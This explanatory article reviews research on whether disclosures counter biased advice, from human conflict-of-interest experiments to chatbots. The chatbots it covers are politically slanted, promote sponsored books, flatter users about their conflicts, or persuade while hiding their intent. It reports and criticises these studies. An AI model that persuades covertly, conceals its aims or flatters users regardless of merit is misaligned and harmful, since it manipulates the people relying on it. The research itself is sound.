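In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or listeners. Advisers examined each jar of money closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for a listener, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then estimated its value. Listeners earned more for accurate estimates. In one condition, advisers also earned more when the listener's estimate was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the listener's estimate was too high, and in one of these, listeners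 saw a note disclosing this incentive in large bold type under the advice.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advice more biased. Advisers with a hidden conflict exaggerated by about $3 over their private estimates, and advisers whose conflict the listener knew about exaggerated by about $7. Listeners did discount the advice more when they saw the note, but not by enough:

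change in estimate = change in advice − change in discount

The advice rose by $4.00 and the average discount by $2.67, so estimates rose by $1.33. The increases in exaggeration and in listeners' errors were statistically significant, but the increases in discounting and in estimates were not.

Individual estimates were further from the truth after disclosure than in either of the other conditions, even though their mean, $18.14, nearly matched the jars' average value of $18.16. The mean was close because most people had undervalued the jars and the inflated advice happened to offset this.

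Cain offers two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected listeners to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. The experiment can't separate these motives. He also argues that listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it and tend to think of bias as deliberate corruption. Someone who believes their adviser is honest may then see little to correct, even though an honest adviser can be biased without realising it.

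A follow-up experiment fixed some of the weaknesses of the coin-jar experiment. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Listeners received details of each house and kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers with a conflict to disclose had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advice averaged about $204,000 from advisers paid for accuracy, $236,000 from those with a hidden conflict and $255,000 from those with a disclosed one.

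This time the extra discounting was significant. Even so, estimates were $8,000 to $9,000 higher with disclosure than without, a difference that could be due to chance. The advice had risen by about $19,000, so listeners must have discounted it by roughly $11,000 more, or a little over half of the extra exaggeration. They also earned over a third less per house than listeners who didn't know about the conflict. Learning the true prices of earlier houses didn't detectably help them, though they had only two rounds to use that information.

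If the advisers hadn't changed their advice, disclosure would probably have helped the house buyers, because the buyers' extra discounting was in the right direction. This matters for AI because a notice that software adds to a chatbot's finished answer can't make that answer more biased, and a chatbot has no guilt for the notice to relieve. But an operator that expects users to discount the answers could still rewrite the chatbot's instructions to make it push harder. The listeners' half of the problem applies to chatbots too.

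### When disclosure by advisers helps

Cain expects disclosure to help people who know how much to discount for a particular conflict of interest, such as institutional investors or experienced lawyers, and he doesn't conclude that it is generally harmful. Patients and home buyers rarely have that knowledge. Most chatbot users are probably closer to the home buyers, since they have seldom seen the same model answer the same question with and without a given influence.

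Evidence from medicine is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions for branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A 2012 federal law had little effect on average payments from drug companies but led to higher payments to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose for those who accepted more.

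These results don't show whether patients discounted their doctors' advice. The Massachusetts law may have worked by making doctors more careful about how their prescribing would look. Similarly, users in the Grok incidents benefited because xAI changed its product, not because they each learned to correct for the influence.

### Politically slanted chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether people who notice a chatbot's slant resist it better. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. All three ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The researchers gave the slanted versions a hidden instruction to answer as a "radical left US Democrat" or a "radical right US Republican" without using words that would reveal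 this.

Each participant did two tasks. In the first, they gave their opinions on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve), discussed the topics with the chatbot, and gave their opinions again. In the second, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. The chatbot commented on their first budget, and they could revise it after at least three messages.

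People's opinions often moved towards the chatbot's political side, even when that side was not their own. On topics that liberals usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot had about four times the odds of a more conservative shift than Democrats who talked to the neutral one. On topics that conservatives usually support, they had about 2.7 times the odds. The liberal chatbot moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on conservative topics but had no detectable effect on liberal ones, perhaps because the neutral chatbot had already moved people to the left on those.

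The budgets changed too. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose chatbot leaned against their party.

| Area | Democrats, conservative chatbot | Republicans, liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both groups, a conversation that typically lasted about five messages moved more than 8% of the budget to the other party's priorities. Four of these eight changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

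After using a slanted chatbot, 54% of people said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between its effect on them and on those who hadn't noticed the bias, and concluded that recognising the bias didn't reduce its influence.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers randomly assigned the slant, but they couldn't randomly assign who noticed it. The people who noticed may have differed in other ways, or may have noticed because the chatbot had pushed them especially hard. Participants were also asked about bias only after they had submitted their opinions and budgets, so some may not have recognised the slant until the question prompted them.

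The comparison was also small, with about 25 people from each party noticing the slant of each biased chatbot, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lacked the statistical power to find an effect. Their statistical model may also be a problem, because they describe adding recognition as a control variable. By itself, that variable measures whether people who noticed the slant moved further left or right overall. The model would need a term combining recognition with the direction of the slant to test whether those people moved less towards the chatbot's side.

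The same doubts apply to the more hopeful finding that prior knowledge of AI gave some protection. People rated their own knowledge, and the effect reached the usual 5% threshold only among Democrats discussing conservative topics, though two budget comparisons came close. If each party was tested once on each kind of topic and each budget area, there were 12 tests. That many independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance 46% of the time. The groups also differed in other ways. Democrats who claimed more knowledge of AI were about six years younger on average than those who claimed less. Among Republicans, 14 of the 71 who claimed more knowledge were women, compared with 43 of the 79 who claimed less.

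Even a user who is sure that a chatbot leans left or right may struggle to correct for it. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in the persuasion techniques the three chatbots used, such as appeals to values or authority, but the chatbots emphasised different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot wrote about the safety of citizens and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about an equitable society and vulnerable residents. All of these are legitimate considerations. A reader who knows the direction of the slant still doesn't know which considerations the chatbot has left out, or how much they would have mattered.

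### Charts of an AI's ethnic bias

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of showing people a chart of an AI's bias while they made decisions. The participants were 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, who decided whether to grant parole. The researchers built the cases from real criminal records, adjusted so that Black and white candidates had the same histories and the same rate of reoffending. Every participant made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and the chart. The chart showed how ethnically biased the AI was, which group it disadvantaged and how much each fact about the candidates contributed.

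Daish and colleagues measured fairness partly by the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. They report that the gap shrank significantly, while overall accuracy stayed the same. The last row below, which is not from the study, shows the average gap to expect by chance from people who are equally accurate for both groups and right 60% of the time.

| Measure | No AI | AI recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
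|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The improvement could come entirely from the number of decisions. With eight decisions, a person judges four Black and four white candidates, so one extra mistake in one group creates a gap of 25 points. With 32 decisions, the same mistake creates a gap of about 6 points. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers of decisions, but in every condition the gaps they observed are no larger than chance would produce. The gap between male and female candidates shrank in much the same way, from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0 points, although the charts were about ethnicity.

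Participants' decisions to deny parole became more accurate. The share of denied candidates who had in fact reoffended rose from 45.3% without AI to 53.5% with recommendations and 62.8% with charts. The 45.3% figure is suspiciously low, though, because half of the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time should be right in more than half of their denials. Someone who denied parole to few or none of eight candidates would have an unstable or meaningless score, which may have pulled that average down.

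There was also no real AI bias for participants to correct. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that they were right half the time for every group, and generated the charts with random numbers. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked about the charts, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time, so many would have corrected in the wrong direction if they had acted on their reading of the chart. They also found the system harder to use with the chart. A better test would use recommendations with a known bias, charts that describe it accurately and the same number of decisions in each condition.

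### General warnings and specific information

Many warnings about AI make people aware of a bias without giving its direction or size. The European Union's AI Act relies partly on this general awareness. Under Article 14, overseers of high-risk systems are expected to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that overseers who systematically over-correct could develop a bias against AI outputs instead.

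*The Influence of Instructions to Correct for Bias on Social Judgments* (Khan, Dang and Mack, 2014) shows how a vague instruction to correct for bias can reverse its effect. In the experiment, 130 female students judged a man who suggested that a woman get a tutor after he heard about her mediocre grades. Women with traditional views of gender judged him more favourably than women with egalitarian views did. In another group, who were first told to watch for anything that might bias their answers and adjust for it, but not what the bias might be, the egalitarian women judged him more favourably. When the man was plainly rude, everyone judged him unfavourably, so the instruction mattered most where the facts left room for interpretation.

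A general warning can also make a user's estimates less accurate when only some answers are biased. Suppose a chatbot overstates the value of one house in five by $50,000 and is right about the others. The average overstatement is $10,000. A buyer who knows this, but not which valuations are wrong, might take $10,000 off all of them. That removes the bias on average, but the buyer is now $40,000 too high on one house and $10,000 too low on each of the other four. The average size of the error rises from $10,000 to $16,000, although the average squared error, which gives more weight to large errors, falls. A notice that identified the inflated valuation and the amount would let the buyer correct only that one.

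Knowing the direction of a bias doesn't always reduce its effect. Cain describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that whoever supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. A third group read only that the person might have wanted to influence them one way or another, and a fourth that the number was random. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference. With about 28 students per warning, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the directional warnings showed no sign of working better than the vague one.

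A warning in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* worked much better. People in that experiment gave higher ratings to options whose good points speakers had repeated, although the repetition added no new information. On a scale where zero means no bias, this bias averaged 28.3 without a warning. It averaged about 9 among people who learned that the repetitions came from speakers with a vested interest, so the warning removed roughly two-thirds of the bias.

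The difference may lie in what people could do with the warning. Those who knew which speakers to distrust could ignore the repetitions and still use the facts, while a student who distrusted the suggested population had little else to go on. The loan experiment by Goyal and colleagues fits this explanation. Learning of the AI's bias helped participants who could also see how the bias operated through an applicant's university, because they knew which part of the prediction to doubt.

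People who know exactly how reliable a source is may still give it too much weight. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants chose between colours using sources labelled with their reliability. Sources that were right only 50% of the time still swayed them. When asked, they reported this influence, and correctly reported more of it when more of these sources favoured their choice. They met Wilson and Brekke's awareness condition and had a fair idea of the bias's direction and size, but they didn't remove it. The researchers note that the bias didn't significantly reduce accuracy, so participants may have had little reason to correct it.

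## Labels for sponsorship, flattery and persuasive intent

People need to know the direction and rough size of a bias to correct for it, and chatbot labels differ in how much of this information they provide. Users learn from an identity label only that they are talking to an AI. A sponsorship label marks paid promotions. A tendency warning describes something the system often does, such as flattering its users. An intent disclosure goes further and gives the operator's aim. In 2026, three groups of researchers tested these labels on more than 6,000 people. All three preregistered their experiments, recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

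### A chatbot that promoted books

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues involved 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one title from a catalogue of nearly 5,500, expecting to receive it afterwards. In the chat conditions, one of five leading models showed participants five books per request, one of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. A person choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

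People who reported noticing a bias then picked the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of those books that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed a bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books placed first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books placed first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
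| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which was about the same for all five models.

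In the labelled condition, participants learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books throughout. The rate of choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% without the warning and labels to 55.5% with them, compared with 26.8% for the neutral chatbot. The warning and labels therefore removed about 17% of the increase over the neutral chatbot.

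The drop was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so the labels could have removed more than a third of the influence or none of it. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about 10 points. They ran the unlabelled condition in January and the labelled one in February, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see the labels. This makes the comparison weaker than one within a single study, though a gap of a few weeks probably mattered little.

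The evidence that most of the influence survived is much clearer. Even with the labels, people chose sponsored books about twice as often as they did with the neutral chatbot. A shopper could see the label and still like the book, so choosing a sponsored book was not in itself a mistake. But the software had picked the sponsored books at random, so they suited the shoppers no better than the others did, and the chatbot's sales talk must have made the difference.

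Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported a bias, but this figure doesn't show how many people noticed the labels. The survey asked whether they had noticed any "bias" in the recommendations, and someone who saw the labels might regard openly marked promotion as normal and answer no. It didn't ask whether people remembered the labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants noticed which books were sponsored but didn't apply that knowledge to the chatbot's arguments. When those who reported a bias were asked to identify the promoted books, 87% of their picks were correct.

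The placement of the labels may be part of the problem. On average, the unlabelled persuasive chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the alternatives. It also attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Shoppers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of this belittling, but this is only a correlation, because the models chose their own techniques. A label beside the sponsored book may prompt a shopper to discount the praise for it, but it gives them no reason to think better of the four books that the chatbot has made sound dull.

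The human advisers in Cain's experiments exaggerated more in response to disclosure, but the chatbot did not. It used nearly the same techniques with labels as without, though it sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, it toned down its descriptions and sold fewer sponsored books, but kept about 40% of its persuasive effect. Open promotion with labels sold more than covert promotion (55.5% against 40.7%), so an operator who only wanted sales would have done better to label the books and promote them hard than to promote them covertly.

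### What people did after learning the truth

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, which suggests that people valued the promoted books no less than the ones they found by searching. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had produced real conviction, but that is generous, because most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40.

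The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, and offered participants the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search engine. In the labelled condition, 23 of the 155 people who had kept their book switched to the cash, and three switched from the cash to the book.

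The drop is odd if people had already learned what they needed to know from the labels. The debriefing may have added information, or people may have reacted to hearing the experience described as manipulation. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it.

### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Flattery poses a different problem because it concerns the user's own conduct rather than a product. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses data from 2,610 people who had been in a dispute, for instance after excluding someone from an event or group. Each discussed the conflict over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

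Every group except the control saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version said only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The longest version added that such behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations. An effect of −0.18 would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of the ratings to about the 43rd.

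| Measure | AI label | Flattery warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
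| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both flattery warnings significantly reduced trust, perceived objectivity and the likelihood of returning. Neither significantly changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to apologise, make amends or change. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the AI without reducing its influence on them.

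The longer warning reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and belief in being right by 0.09. Only one of these effects was statistically significant, but they are almost the same size, so the results don't show that the warning affected one more than the other.

Ibrahim and colleagues had also decided in advance to count an effect as negligible only if its 95% confidence interval ruled out an improvement as large as 0.15. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair the conflict, they extend to 0.17 with the shorter warning and 0.09 with the longer one. Only the last result counts as negligible. The other three are inconclusive, though they make a large benefit unlikely.

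The share of the influence that the warnings removed also cannot be calculated, because every participant talked to the flattering model. Earlier experiments with a non-flattering comparison found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair their conflicts, but the size of that effect in this study is unknown.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for why the warnings had little effect, none of which they tested. First, flattery may work by making people feel understood, which a warning about accuracy doesn't address. Consistent with this, people still felt just as understood, validated and cared for with the warnings. Second, users may accept that chatbots flatter people but assume that it happens to others. Third, a warning may give users a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them more willing to rely on it.

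A simpler possibility is that the warnings understated the problem. They said the chatbot *may* agree with people who are wrong, but its instructions were to side with everyone. Participants who felt sure they were right had little reason to think the warning applied to them. A banner that disclosed this instruction would have made clear that the chatbot's approval was no evidence that they were right, since it would have approved whatever they had done. Nobody appears to have tested such a banner.

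### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a disclosure of this kind for political persuasion. In their study, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each rated a policy from 0 to 100 on three questions, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on a GPT-5.6 model instructed to persuade through facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants knew that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers chose 60 policies on which an earlier study had found relatively strong persuasion.

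A control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card stating that their conversation partner was an AI, with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, and a banner repeated the message during the chat. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted those instructions. The card explained that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions, and that it had instructions to hide its aim. Everyone who saw a card had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds.

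| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position | Correctly recalled the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points | Not applicable |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 97.8% |
| AI label and intent disclosure | 6.3 points | 79.1% |

The AI label made no meaningful difference. The 90% confidence interval for its effect ran from −2.0 to +2.1 points, well within the 3.7-point equivalence margin the researchers had set. People noticed the label but learned nothing from it, since 98% of the control group, who saw no label, also knew they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of that group falsely remembered seeing an AI label.

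The intent disclosure reduced the shift in opinion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). If opinions would not have changed without the chatbot, the disclosure removed about half of the chatbot's influence. About a fifth of the group shown the disclosure didn't recall it. Allowing for this, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of 8.6 points among people who registered the disclosure.

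People who saw the chatbot's instructions also argued back more. In the chat, 15.5% openly disagreed, using a phrase such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the control group. They rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group.

People who are persuaded less don't necessarily judge better. An automated check rated about 96% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so someone who dismissed them because of the disclosure might have ended up with a less informed opinion. But accurate facts can still give a slanted picture when the chatbot presents only those that favour one side. As with the slanted chatbots that Fisher and colleagues tested, people could know which way the chatbot was pushing without knowing how much to discount what it said.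 Because policy questions have no agreed correct answer, the experiment can't establish whether a shift of 6 points was closer to the right response than one of 13.

Some of the reduction may also reflect what people were willing to report. They had read that the chatbot was meant to change their opinion, and minutes later they had to state that opinion, so admitting a large change could have felt like admitting defeat. The book experiment is less open to this problem because it measured a choice that people expected to have consequences.

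### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result with the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about others' attempts to influence them, including their motives and tactics. Someone who recognises a tactic can treat a claim as part of a sales pitch and look for its weak points. The model predicts that disclosure helps when it reveals a motive people hadn't recognised, and adds little when the motive is already obvious.

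This fits the results of the political experiment well. The intent disclosure raised awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale compared with the AI label, or about half a standard deviation. The AI label alone, which identifies the speaker as a machine but doesn't disclose any intent to persuade, didn't significantly change awareness.

It remains unproven that the disclosure works by prompting counterarguments. Participants answered the questions about persuasion and counterarguing after giving their final opinions, so those who had resisted may have decided only afterwards that they had noticed the chatbot's persuasion and argued against it. Researchers could test the explanation by giving everyone the same disclosure and distracting some of them with a memory task during the chat. If the explanation is right, the disclosure should protect the distracted people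 less.

The book experiment also fits the theory poorly. The warning and labels nearly doubled the share of people who noticed a bias but barely changed what people chose. Shoppers who recognise a sales pitch may still follow it when they have no other information about the books.

### Why the intent disclosure worked better

The table compares the disclosures in the three experiments.

| Disclosure | What people learned | When they saw it | Kind of influence | Effect on the influence |
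|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (Ibrahim and colleagues) | The chatbot is an AI | During the chat | Validation | None detected |
| Identity (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | The chatbot is an AI | Before and during | Factual argument | Too small to matter |
| Tendency (Ibrahim and colleagues) | It may agree with you when you are wrong | During the chat | Validation | Small at most |
| Sponsorship (Salvi and colleagues) | It will promote some books, and which ones | Before and during | Sales talk | Removed about 17%, possibly by chance |
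| Intent (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Its goal, method and exact instructions | Before and during | Factual argument | Removed about half |

The researchers warned the book shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain products, so hidden intent doesn't fully explain why the label failed. But the shoppers didn't see the instruction to nudge them strongly and to make the sponsored books much more attractive than the rest. "Sponsored" could mean no more than a paid position at the top of a list, and such placement hardly changed anyone's choice.

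Specificity is therefore a plausible explanation. The political participants knew exactly which position to be wary of, and they could read the chatbot's instructions, much as Grok's users could read the line about ignoring sources. The equivalent for a sponsored laptop would be a notice that the manufacturer had paid and that the operator had told the chatbot to recommend this model and play down its rivals.

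People may have reacted just as much to the secrecy, because the card revealed that the chatbot had orders not to admit its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested a package and can't separate the effects of its parts. An honest operator would have no such order to disclose, so its disclosure might have less effect.

The warnings also differed in timing. Participants in the political experiment had to spend ten seconds on the card before the chatbot's first message, while the flattery warnings appeared only as a banner above a conversation about something personal. A warning seen beforehand lets people examine each argument as it arrives. But the book shoppers also got a warning in advance, so timing alone can't explain the results.

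The kind of influence may be the most important difference. A reader who suspects a factual argument is wrong can look for a counterexample, but validation contains little to refute, and a user who discounts the chatbot's opinion may still come away feeling calmer and more justified. The political participants also had the advantage of having stated their own view before the chat, which gave them a position to return to. The book shoppers hadn't chosen anything yet, and the people discussing a conflict didn't rate their own conduct until afterwards.

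These explanations are all untested because the experiments differed in several ways at once. The labels on books reduced the influence by roughly 0.12 standard deviations, the flattery warnings by up to 0.09, and the intent disclosure by 0.25, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the true effects may be closer than these estimates. A better experiment would use one chatbot and vary only the disclosure, showing some people just the chatbot's goal, others its full instructions, and others the instructions with the order to conceal them. Running it with both an arguing and a flattering chatbot would show whether validation is harder to resist than argument.

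### The EU's rule on chatbots

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, two days after the political experiment ended. Its first paragraph requires providers of chatbots and other systems meant to interact directly with people to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their AI label on this rule, although the Article doesn't prescribe a particular design.

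The rule could still be useful despite this result, because it is meant to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person, and hardly anyone in this experiment was at risk of that. An identity label could matter far more on a phone call or in a message from an account that looks human. But the experiment does show that regulators shouldn't count on an identity label to protect people from persuasion when those people already know they are using a chatbot.

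Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest applying the logic of the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising to AI chatbots, which the regulation doesn't cover. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main reasons why those people were selected. Under similar rules for chatbots, users would learn a chatbot's purpose and instructions as well as the fact that they are talking to a machine.

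The operator would write the disclosure, so a company could describe its chatbot's goal as "helping you choose" and leave out the instruction to favour one brand. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Even an honest disclosure would cover only what the operator intended, not a preference the model picked up in training or a line an outsider planted in a user's stored memory.

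### Advertising labels in ChatGPT

Advertising in ChatGPT is currently quite different from the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements normally appear below an answer, on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. They run on systems separate from the chat model, which by default doesn't have access to which advertisement is on the user's screen. If the separation works as described, the label covers all of the paid influence, and the closest comparison is with the sponsored search results, which people chose little more often than chance. The 61.2% figure is a warning about what chatbot advertising could become, not an estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's current advertisements.

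Users can also open a menu on each advertisement to learn why they are seeing it. The reasons may include the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, past chats and memory. Advertisers' bids also count when several advertisements are eligible. OpenAI originally described the label as "sponsored", but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026) reported in June that the company had changed it to "Ad".

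In March, OpenAI reported that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. These results don't show how much the advertisements influence what people buy. In the book experiment, people who talked to the persuasive chatbot rated the experience as highly as those who talked to the neutral one.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, a newer format that more closely resembles the experiment. Clicking on an advertisement opens a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that these conversations carry a clear advertising label and stay separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

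That separation protects the ordinary answers. Inside the sponsored conversation, though, the same agent explains the product, answers objections and may compare it with alternatives, all under one label. Users have chosen to talk to a company's representative, so they may already be on their guard, as the persuasion knowledge model would predict. But the labelled chatbot in the book experiment still sold many sponsored books to people who had been warned. A more useful label would disclose what the business had told the agent to promote and whether the agent could recommend a competitor.

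### A right to know

A label can be worth having even if it changes no decision. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on the philosophical view that covert influence is wrong because its purpose is concealed. On this view, secretly using a chatbot to steer a shopper towards a sponsored laptop wrongs them even if they would have bought it anyway. The operator has used their trust for a purpose they didn't know about and had no chance to refuse. A label gives them that chance.

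People may also use the information to decide something other than the question at hand, such as whether to leave the conversation, switch to a paid plan without advertisements, or complain. A shopper might keep the recommended laptop but still want a law against the way the chatbot recommended it. In the political experiment, people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against organisations that use them.

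The main objection is that labels can make things worse by appearing to solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a false sense of protection, and a company could point to its label when a customer complains of manipulation. This is a good reason to combine labels with limits on what chatbots may do, rather than to drop the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals and restricting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use.

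A right to know also sets a standard for labels. People must learn from them what they are entitled to know, whether or not they act on it. By that standard, the AI label in the political experiment added almost nothing, because nearly everyone already knew. The intent disclosure did much better, although about one person in five couldn't recall it a few minutes later.
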